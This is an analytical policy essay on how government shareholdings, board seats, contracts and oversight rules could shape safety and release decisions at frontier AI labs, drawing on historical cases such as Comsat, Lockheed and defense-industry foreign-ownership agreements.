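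The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued the opposite in October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A lab benefits from the skill and reputation of its safety staff even if it overrules them, and a resignation can get more attention than an internal memo. Staying can also change a person, as at Crypto AG, where some engineers came to ask fewer questions.

The older cases give some support to both sides. Fitzgerald achieved a great deal from inside the Pentagon, but he could take what he knew to Congress. Tamosaitis was still on the URS payroll when he wrote to the safety board, and his letter achieved more than his 50-point list. Boisjoly's memos about the space shuttle's seals mattered most after he gave them to a commission. Each of them had inside knowledge and found someone outside their organization with the power to act on it. A loyal insider who tells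 only a manager, or a former employee with no evidence, is missing one of the two.

Employees who object have reason to stay long enough to document the problem and take it to an independent body, if one exists and they can lawfully reach it. Leaving makes more sense when they have already tried that, or when staying would mean helping with the dangerous work. Resigning is least effective for someone with classified evidence, who still cannot explain why they left. The lab loses a critic, and the public learns only that somebody quit.

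## Government directors, golden shares and equity stakes

A government that owns shares in an AI developer or appoints directors to its board may be able to vote on a safety decision, or on who makes it, whereas employees who object can only try to persuade the people who decide. The government's power depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights that come with it.

### What shares and directors let a government do

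An ordinary share carries a vote on matters such as electing directors or approving a merger, but it doesn't let its owner tell managers when to release a product. The owner of a passive share keeps the financial return but agrees not to vote, or to vote as the board recommends. A golden share lets its owner veto certain company decisions, even if it pays nothing.

A government can also put someone on the board, either by appointing a director itself or by approving one the company has chosen. Both kinds of director can vote and read the board's papers. A board observer can attend meetings and usually sees the papers, but cannot vote.

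Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, regardless of who appointed them. A government appointee therefore could not properly vote for an early release just because the Pentagon wanted the model. Both labs are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives any director more freedom to vote for a costly delay on safety grounds.

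OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that they would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The chair of its safety committee also gained the right to observe the company's board meetings. Delaware obtained these terms without owning any shares, because its attorney general supervises the charity that controls OpenAI.

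In the US rules on foreign investment, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide a company's important matters, "whether or not exercised," through means such as a dominant minority of the votes, board representation, a special share or contractual arrangements. By that standard, a government with a veto over a lab's important decisions could count as controlling the lab even if it never used the veto.

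### The rules for foreign-owned defense firms

The most developed American model for dividing power on a board is meant to keep secrets from foreign owners. eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI when a foreign owner could use its power to gain unauthorized access to secrets or to harm the company's performance of a classified contract. Such a company cannot do classified work, but it can qualify by signing an agreement that limits the owner's power. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers the main rule, 32 CFR 117.11, and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the options.

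| Foreign owner's position | Agreement | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few shares to elect a director, such as 10% | Board resolution | Hold its shares, without a board seat |
| A minority stake with a board seat, such as 25% | Security control agreement | Take part in business decisions through its director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | Take part in business decisions through one or two directors |
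| Effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Approve or reject five major steps, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing |

Under a special security agreement, the board has three outside directors who are US citizens with clearances, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two directors who represent the foreign owner. The outside directors and the cleared officers form a permanent Government Security Committee, which oversees everything classified or subject to export controls. If the foreign owner asked for a classified design, the committee could refuse, and the owner's directors could not overrule it because they do not sit on it. The company reports on its compliance every year, and the agreement expires after five years.

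A proxy agreement goes further. Three DCSA-approved US citizens with no previous ties to the company or its owner take over the owner's votes and run the company almost as if they owned it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes this as negating foreign control, whereas a special security agreement only mitigates it.

Outside directors owe a duty to the company as well as a duty to shield it from its owner. ISI Defense, which advises contractors, attributes their friction with the rest of the board to this dual duty. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, by the lawyers Brower and Capito (2025), warns owners that a troublesome outside director is hard to remove and may complain to the government about improper control. Owners may find this annoying, but a director who was easy to remove would offer little protection.

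This approach would be harder to use for AI safety. An outside director under these agreements has a narrow job, with a fairly clear test of whether an unauthorized person could get hold of a secret. Directors deciding whether an AI model was safe enough to release would have no such test. The approach also rests on the assumption that the government is the party that needs protection. If officials were pressing for a risky release, directors who needed the government's approval might be poorly placed to resist. There seems to be no public evidence on whether these boards have led defense firms to take more or less technical risk.

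### Comsat's presidential directors

In 1962, Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build an international satellite network with foreign partners. Comsat was a private, for-profit company, and the government owned none of its shares. But the president appointed three of its fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

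The law did not give the three presidential directors a veto or spell out any special duty to the public. Two early appointees also had demanding jobs elsewhere, George Meany as head of the AFL-CIO union federation and Frederic Donner as chairman of General Motors. The government had stronger powers outside the boardroom, since the Federal Communications Commission regulated Comsat's rates and the president supervised its dealings with foreign governments.

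Congress had already put five government directors on the Union Pacific railroad's board in the 1860s, but insiders still overcharged the railroad for its construction through Crédit Mobilier, a company they controlled. Comsat had no comparable scandal, and it launched its first satellite in 1965. There is no good evidence that its presidential directors made it more or less willing to take technical risks. The other twelve directors could always outvote them, and the law gave them no staff or information that the rest of the board lacked.

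### Lockheed's loan guarantee

Lockheed nearly went bankrupt in 1971. It had lost heavily on military work, including the C-5A, and then Rolls-Royce collapsed while making the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, with the measure passing the Senate by one vote. A board made up of the treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission managed the guarantee.

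Lockheed needed the guaranteed loans to survive, so the loan board had a good deal of power over it, even though the board owned no Lockheed shares and appointed no directors. The board could examine the company's accounts, restrict its dividends and demand collateral.

In August 1975, Lockheed admitted that it had paid at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organizations since 1970. The loan board had access to Lockheed's accounts but had not exposed the payments. It pressed Lockheed to stop them but left the guarantee in place. The company's two top executives resigned the following February, after Senate hearings revealed payments in Japan and several European countries. Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977.

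The board had a financial reason to be lenient. Some of the Japanese bribes had helped to sell the TriStar, and if the TriStar failed, the Treasury might have to repay Lockheed's banks. Withdrawing the guarantee could have caused the loss the board was trying to prevent. One of the board's three members also led the SEC, which was investigating Lockheed at the time. The guarantee ended in 1977 at no cost to taxpayers, who earned about $30 million in fees.

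The guarantee probably did not cause the bribery. Lockheed had paid foreign officials before 1971, and other aerospace companies did so without a government guarantee. The case is therefore weak evidence that such guarantees affect risk-taking, but it is an example of a government that could lose money by punishing a company too severely.

### Four modern stakes compared

More recent arrangements give governments a narrower and more explicit set of rights.

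| Company | What the state holds | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems (Britain) | One £1 special share with no vote | Its consent is necessary to change rules that cap any foreign holder at 15% of the votes and require a British chief executive and a mostly British board |
| US Steel | One golden share with no dividend | It can appoint one director and veto cuts to promised investment, a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfers of jobs or production abroad, and certain plant closures |
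| Intel | 9.9% of the ordinary shares at the time of the deal | It has no board seat or special access to information, must usually vote with the board, and can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business |
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit | 1%, through a state-backed company | It can appoint one of three directors and reportedly has a say in strategy, mergers, senior executives' pay and content |

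The British government's special share keeps BAE British but gives ministers no say over how the company tests weapons or wins orders. Britain has influenced BAE in other ways. In December 2006, prosecutors dropped an investigation into its sales to Saudi Arabia because they feared losing Saudi help against terrorism. The special share played no part in that decision, and there is no evidence that the share made BAE more or less cautious. BAE's American subsidiary works under a special security agreement, so the British and American governments each limit who can control part of the business.

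The United States obtained its golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. President Trump personally holds its vetoes while in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Within three months, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that Trump would block the plan.

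That veto changed a business decision, but the published rights do not cover safety. In August 2025, an explosion at US Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers. Nothing connects the golden share to the accident, but a government that wants to keep old plants open to protect jobs could find it awkward to support closing one on safety grounds.

Intel gave the government shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that the company was already due to receive. The price was $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder, and by mid-2026 it was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. There is no evidence yet that the stake has changed the risks Intel takes, though the company warned investors that the stake might hurt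 sales abroad.

Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Trump praised Tan after they met, and Tan kept his job. The government put great pressure on Intel before owning any of its shares, so the passive terms of the stake are a poor measure of the government's influence.

China's special management shares combine a tiny holding with a strong position on the board. In 2021, a state-backed company reportedly paid about $300,000 for 1% of the ByteDance unit that held important Chinese licenses. It put an official with a background in internet regulation on that unit's board. ByteDance develops advanced AI models, so this is the closest existing parallel to a government director at a frontier lab. TikTok, which ByteDance created, maintained that the stake had no effect on business outside China.

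The special management shares seem intended mainly to control what people can read and watch. There is no good evidence on how they affect accidents or product safety. Fisman and Wang found higher death rates at politically connected Chinese firms, but those connections came from former officials in top jobs, not from state shareholdings. China's state investors also support young companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had both state and private venture funding, in which 71% received the state's money first.

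### State ownership and risk-taking

*The Role of State and Foreign Owners in Corporate Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) examines 381 newly privatized firms in 57 countries, many still partly owned by the state. It measures risk-taking mainly by how much a firm's profits varied. Firms in which the state kept a larger share took less risk, while those with more foreign ownership took more. The strength of a country's institutions also affected the results.

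One explanation is that politicians want steady employment and few failures, and gain little from a risky investment that pays off years later. Another is that governments held on to the firms that were already the most stable.

A state shareholder would not necessarily make an AI lab safer. A firm with steady profits can still endanger the public. The public utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study broke pollution rules more often than private ones. A cautious state owner might cancel an expensive research project but still rush out a model that was nearly ready to sell. Most of the firms in the privatization study were former state companies, while the leading AI labs started private and grew very quickly.

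### Former officials on lab boards

A government can influence a board without having the right to a seat on it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who directed the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. The Cairo Review reports that his appointment strengthened a belief in China that frontier AI was becoming an American weapons project.

OpenAI, not the government, chose Nakasone, and he owes his duty to the company. An outside director at a foreign-owned defense firm, by contrast, has a formal duty to protect the government's secrets. But Nakasone joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI later gave the power to delay a model's release, so a few votes on that committee could matter more than a large block of ordinary shares.

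Nakasone's experience at the NSA is useful because the agency knows a great deal about how foreign spies might steal a model's weights. He may also know whom to call when a lab finds something dangerous. But someone who spent a career in intelligence might give the agency's view too much weight, or colleagues might assume he knew something they did not. Nobody has shown that he acted on the NSA's behalf at OpenAI.

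Former officials on a company's board can explain how the government makes decisions, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they can't guarantee what it will do. In February 2026, the company appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Two weeks later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI labs

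The idea of a government stake in AI labs came partly from the industry. Sam Altman first raised it with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the returns to citizens.

The talks became public in June, when NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials had spoken with AI companies about the government taking shares in them. Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June and described an arrangement in which the public "becomes a partner" with the companies. His remarks surprised some of those companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher,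 2026) reported that OpenAI would donate its shares.

In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said OpenAI wanted other labs to hand over similar stakes. Competition Policy International's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $850 billion, which would make a 5% stake worth $42.5 billion. The reports do not make clear whether the shares would carry votes, which matters more to safety decisions than whether the stake is 4% or 6%.

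Anthropic supports sharing the wealth from AI but has not publicly offered the government any stock. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company was not in talks about providing equity. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. The Financial Express reported that Anthropic was exploring a "digital dividend." Taxes would raise money without giving the government a board seat, and Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

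U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake with full voting rights. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, their computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The government would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding a special class with extra votes.

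Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the stake allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. One would represent public safety or national security, and another would need experience with AI. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The bill would let the directors they chose put these goals ahead of profit, which ordinary company law might not allow.

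With half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. Sanders told reporters that the votes would let the public prevent harmful AI developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months, so the public could see whether it had used its power to block decisions.

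But the bill would forbid the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinated competing companies' conduct. This would protect customers from a state-run cartel. It might also prevent the commission from making every lab delay a dangerous kind of model at once, which is the most valuable thing a common owner could do for safety. Labs often justify moving quickly by pointing to their rivals, and a commission that had to treat each lab separately would leave that pressure in place.

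Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the bill and warned against federal stakes more generally, although Ma (2026) reported that he understood the bill's appeal. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

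None of these proposals appears to have produced a deal or a law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted in late August that the White House had released no details as of July. Roll Call judged that the Sanders bill, now S. 4825, was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it does not, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a shareholding state would want faster releases

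A government that owned part of a lab would profit when a popular model went on sale and lose money when officials delayed one. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting the company's models. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that equity makes a government focus on whether its investment pays off. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* likewise predicts that government directors would create perverse incentives.

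Supporters of a small stake can reasonably reply that a passive 5% holding would give officials no votes. They can also point out that the government would already have a larger financial interest in a profitable lab through the 21% federal corporate tax.

A rough example, with invented figures for the delay and the danger, shows how much the size of the stake could matter. Suppose postponing a model would reduce OpenAI's $850 billion value by 2%, or $17 billion, while releasing it on time would raise the chance of a $20 billion disaster by 5 percentage points. Releasing on time would then add $1 billion in expected harm.

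| Government's stake | Its loss on the shares from a delay | Expected harm from releasing on time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.85 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1 billion |

Officials who compared only these two amounts would delay the model if the government owned 5% of the developer, but not if it owned 50%. Real officials would also consider customers, competitors, taxes and their own reputations. The people who manage the shares may not be the people who answer for a disaster. A fund manager judged by the portfolio's value could favor an early release even with a very small stake.

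Payments to the public could make safety delays unpopular. The Sanders bill would authorize annual spending of 5% of the fund's average market value, and Sanders estimated that the first payments would be about $1,000 a person. If delays kept the value of the holdings 10% lower for a year, each payment might fall by about $100. Commissioners could still vote for caution, since the bill lets them put public safety ahead of profit, but they would have to justify the smaller payments to voters.

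A stake could also make a government more careful. The state pays for many of the consequences of a disaster, including emergency services and lost tax revenue, whether or not it owns shares. But a government that owned shares would also lose money if it punished a lab unfairly. If the US government had owned 5% of Anthropic in March 2026, it would have borne a small part of the damage from designating the company a supply-chain risk. In the refusal model, that would slightly reduce the chance of retaliation, though probably not enough to stop an angry official.

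The lack of votes is a limited safeguard, because the government already has other ways to affect a release. Tom's Hardware noted that news of OpenAI's 5% offer came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. The timing does not prove that OpenAI was trying to win goodwill, especially since Altman had raised the idea more than a year earlier. But even passive shares would give the government a financial interest in a release it could already delay.

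The administration has accepted a similar conflict before. In 2025, AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Those licenses exist to protect national security, yet the government would earn more by approving more sales. Outsiders now have a reason to doubt that officials judged each sale on its merits, even if they did. Quartz suggested that foreign customers might also question the independence of an American AI lab with a large state shareholder, as the United States had questioned that of the Chinese company Huawei.

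The conflict would be sharper if the government owned part of one lab and none of its rivals. OpenAI wants every major lab to contribute shares, but Anthropic had not joined the talks when Reuters reported on them in July. If only OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake, the government would gain when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, while its agencies would still be testing both companies' unreleased models. Even if the government had good reason to delay an Anthropic model, Anthropic would find the decision hard to trust, particularly if the evidence was classified.

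## Rules that would protect safety decisions in a partly state-controlled lab

A government that buys a lab's models, owns some of its shares and tests its products for danger has conflicting interests. Rules can limit the damage by specifying what each official does, what they must record, and who can check their work. The historical cases suggest eight such rules, each with a drawback.

### Commercial pressure as the comparison

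A lab free of state control still makes its safety decisions under commercial pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed but argued that Anthropic should not set the pace itself, since it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

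Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release models quickly, while much of the possible harm would fall on other people. Labs may weaken their own rules under this pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a version of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

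The main national check on this pressure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves.

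Governments also compete to lead in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump rejected an earlier version of the June order on reviewing unreleased models because he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. A rule is therefore worth having if it leads to better decisions than a lab would make alone, even if officials sometimes misuse it.

### Separating the buyer, the owner and the regulator

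Separate offices, each with its own head and budget, should buy a lab's models, judge whether they are safe for the public, and manage the government's shares in the lab. An official who negotiated a contract could not also write the risk assessment of the supplier, as one did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant shows the danger of combining these roles, since one agency set both its production targets and its safety rules.

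Separation would spread the government's scarce expertise more thinly. The testing office could borrow NSA code-breakers, as long as they reported only to that office during the loan.

But a regulator independent of the buyer can still come under the industry's influence. The R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of existing companies. Kahn later worked on reforming the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and concluded that only abolishing it would work. An AI safety office would have less reason to protect labs if it didn't control prices or have a duty to keep the labs profitable. Its staff might still hope for jobs at the labs, and its head would still face pressure from the president.

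### A technical authority that can stop a release

SUBSAFE gave the power to stop work to people who were not responsible for the schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar board for a project in which the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The design could also suit a private lab.

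Hastings-Woodhouse models the AGI board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, the AGI board could make binding decisions. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe for a particular use. A supermajority would have to approve steps that might be irreversible, such as letting a new model work inside the lab. The board would judge only technical safety, not military strategy.

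A board like this would also protect the lab by lowering q, the chance of retaliation in the refusal model. An executive who tells a general that the law forbids delivery is less likely to provoke retaliation than one who refuses on principle.

Belfield describes chips that would make such a veto hard to bypass. They would start a large training run only after every required party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The hardware will take time to develop, and it would be less effective at controlling the release of a finished model than at controlling training.

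A board with authority over model releases would cause delays, and some of them would be mistakes. US nuclear regulators can require evidence that a reactor's design has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a large core meltdown each year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that complete safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, and concludes that pauses are likely. Choosing the board would also be difficult, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. It would be safer to start with a board that can delay a release for a fixed time if the model has a capability on a short list of dangerous ones than with a board that has authority over every model.

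### A record of what officials request

Labs would log every request from an official to release, delay or alter a model. Each entry would include the official's name, the reason and the lab's answer, and staff would write down spoken requests within a day. Congress would see the log every month, and the public would see it after perhaps two years. The Pentagon inspector general's twice-yearly reports are a partial precedent. They go to Congress and become public within 60 days, except for parts whose disclosure would threaten national security.

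The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK kept no such record. A log would also have helped outsiders judge the restriction on Fable 5.

A logging rule takes little effort to follow, but it could make officials reluctant to give urgent warnings. The rule could exempt warnings that include no request, such as a tip about a spy.

Officials can also get what they want without asking. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol had no new evidence, but withdrew its recommendation against launching after NASA managers criticized it. A log of NASA's formal requests to Thiokol that night might have been empty. Labs should therefore also record every case in which they weaken a safety recommendation after contact with an official, along with any new evidence for the change or a statement that there was none.

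### Cleared reviewers and a briefed director

A few outside reviewers with security clearances would compare the lab's tests with the government's classified results. At least one independent director would see the same evidence. Amodei has proposed a version of this for labs' own safety work, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). With clearances, they could also examine the government's evidence.

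Crypto AG had a director who knew about the CIA's role, but this did not protect its customers. The lab's independent directors, rather than the agency that wants the model, should therefore choose the reviewers and the director who is briefed.

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so the government would have to clear a pool of reviewers before any dispute arose. It would decide who got into the pool and could remove a reviewer who caused trouble. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges would rarely reverse a removal.

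The briefed director would also need a lawful way to warn the rest of the board. The rule could let the director tell them, in one unclassified statement, whether the secret evidence supports the proposed decision, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it.

### Safety tests that a contract cannot waive

A law could cancel any contract term that required a lab to deliver a model before finishing the tests in its published safety policy. The military could still decide how to use the finished model, so the law would not settle the argument over "any lawful use" terms. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which would have to cover the system with its safeguards in place.

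The Navy was in a hurry when it deferred safety inspections of the submarine Scorpion, and a government department buying AI could be just as impatient. In a war, though, even a two-week wait might lead to deaths, so a cabinet member from outside the buying department could be allowed to sign an emergency waiver, limited to military use on an isolated network.

This rule lets labs write their own tests, so a lab could weaken its policy before signing a contract, and a careful lab might lose the contract to a careless one. Congress or the technical authority would have to set a minimum standard for every supplier, as the Navy does for shipyards.

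### Keeping part of the liability

Rocky Flats' operators had little to lose from accidents because the government paid for most of the damage. A better indemnity would leave the lab with a meaningful share of the cost. The table uses the refusal model to show why the form of that share matters. It applies the model's earlier figures, a $200 million contract and a possible $20 billion disaster, to three levels of liability.

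| What the lab would pay after the disaster | Refusal pays above this added risk, with possible retaliation | With no retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| A quarter, or $5 billion | 11% | 1.2% |
| Only the first $1 billion | 56% | 6% |

Paying the first $1 billion of a loss gives a lab good reason to prevent smaller accidents, but little reason to refuse a dangerous request from a powerful customer. Paying a percentage of the whole loss works better for large disasters, as long as the lab can afford it. A rule could combine the two by making the lab pay the first $1 billion and a quarter of everything beyond that.

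Some companies would refuse useful work on these terms or charge more for it. Liability also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the lab or kill the people who might sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the country needs both regulation and liability, and that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits.

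### A dissent channel outside the customer agency

Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for settling technical disagreements to AI. In the commission's process, a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. Its members should understand the subject and come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI version, a surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the panel would have to resolve the objection rather than just pass it on.

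Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's own internal auditors, but in a partly state-controlled lab they would be too close to the decision. At Hanford, a complaint from the customer agency helped persuade Tamosaitis's employer to remove him. Security-cleared investigators should therefore come from outside both the lab and its customer agency.

Existing law protects a safety warning only if it concerns a "substantial and specific danger," which may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

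Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let any technical employee halt a training run immediately, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the production line. The employee would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. A spy or a resentful employee could abuse this power, although the early review would limit the damage. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because a surrogate cannot hide the identity of the only person who ran a test.

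### Expiry dates on emergency powers

An emergency order to restrict a model, hand it over or keep a finding secret could expire after 30 days unless a more senior official renewed it in writing. Extending it beyond 90 days could require approval from a court or Congress. The NSA's SHAMROCK program had no such deadline and continued for 22 years after the government's last known assurance to the telegraph companies that took part.

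Renewals take time, and a real danger may outlast the deadline. Renewals can also become automatic, so a different person should have to approve each one.

Expiry dates on orders are better at ending a delay than at undoing a rushed release. If officials order a lab to hand over a model's weights, the order can lapse after a month, but the copies will remain. Such orders need review before they take effect, except in the most extreme emergency.

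### One release decision under three kinds of control

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in two weeks, and a military customer wants it on that date to defend its own networks. The lab's tests show that the model can break into well-protected systems without human help. The safety team recommends waiting six weeks for stronger safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who knows | Who decides | Who can object |
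|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | The lab's safety staff and executives, and the customer if they tell it | The chief executive | Safety staff, to their managers |
| Contract with the eight rules | Also the technical authority | The lab or the authority can delay | Any employee, to an outside panel |
| Secret review | Safety staff know the lab's results; officials and a few cleared staff also know the government's | The lab on paper, under pressure from officials | Mainly cleared staff |
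| Secret review with the rules | Also outside reviewers and a briefed director | The lab or the authority can delay | Reviewers, the director and employees |
| State shareholding and board seat | Executives and the directors they inform, including the government's | The chief executive or the board | Directors and safety staff |
| Shareholding with the rules | Also the authority and outside reviewers | The lab or the authority can delay, and the government's director abstains | Independent directors, reviewers and employees |

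With a contract alone, the customer might ask the lab to prove that a delay is necessary, when the safety team can show only that the risk has gone up. The chief executive could then launch on time with weaker safeguards, and people outside the lab might never learn what the team had recommended.

Under the rules, the log would record that call and the authority would see the test results. The rules would also make it easier to treat the military delivery and the public launch as separate decisions. The authority might let the military use the model on an isolated network while everyone else waited.

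Secret review could falsely reassure a lab's leaders. Suppose the government's classified test finds no serious danger, and an official tells the chief executive that the model is fine. The safety team cannot see the test, so it cannot point out that officials used a version with different safeguards. Phone companies relied on the government's surveillance letters in much the same way. Under the rules, a reviewer with security clearance would compare the versions, and the briefed director could tell the board that the secret result was not relevant to the team's finding.

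An intelligence agency that wants to use the model's hacking ability itself might instead ask the lab to delay the public launch indefinitely. An expiry date on the delay would force officials to justify each extension, though they might have a good case.

If the state holds shares in the lab, its director may hear about a safety problem at a board meeting. The government stands to lose money if the launch slips, its military wants the model, and its testers may not have finished. Other directors could take the government director's silence as official approval. A separation rule would stop that director from discussing the launch with the military or the testers, and from voting on it. If the director would have supported a delay, the board would lose that vote.

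These rules would not guarantee the right decision. The technical authority could still approve a dangerous model, or hold back a safe one while a rival released something worse.

### Amodei's and OpenAI's plans

Current proposals disagree most about who should be able to stop a release.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Main check on officials |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The developer or the government | A defined process for government decisions |
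| OpenAI | The developer | The government can evaluate and advise, but not block |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A technical board | Limits on the board's role, audits and a dissent panel |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Mainly the US government | Allies and companies can withdraw |
| R Street Institute | The developer, under general laws | No government ownership or central control |

Stanton (2026) describes Amodei's November plan in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Labs would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs. The law would also moderate the industry's overall pace and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

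Amodei would let the government block training as well as releases, but only through a process designed "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would address Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 letter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A good process would at least show who made each judgment and why.

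Amodei suggests limiting self-improvement by waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successors. Lifland predicts, based on modeling, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and moved the training of its next model from November to January. Lifland estimates that the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

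OpenAI would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. The company would publish the findings and its response, but could launch over CAISI's objections. It could also launch without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline would stop a slow agency from holding up a safe product, but it would also let a president who wanted faster releases weaken the review by cutting CAISI's staff. A short automatic extension of the deadline would be a better default.

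OpenAI's plan also suggests that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. But the Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 letter and will share control of the US Steel golden share after Trump leaves office, so it would be a poor place for an office meant to be separate from both roles.

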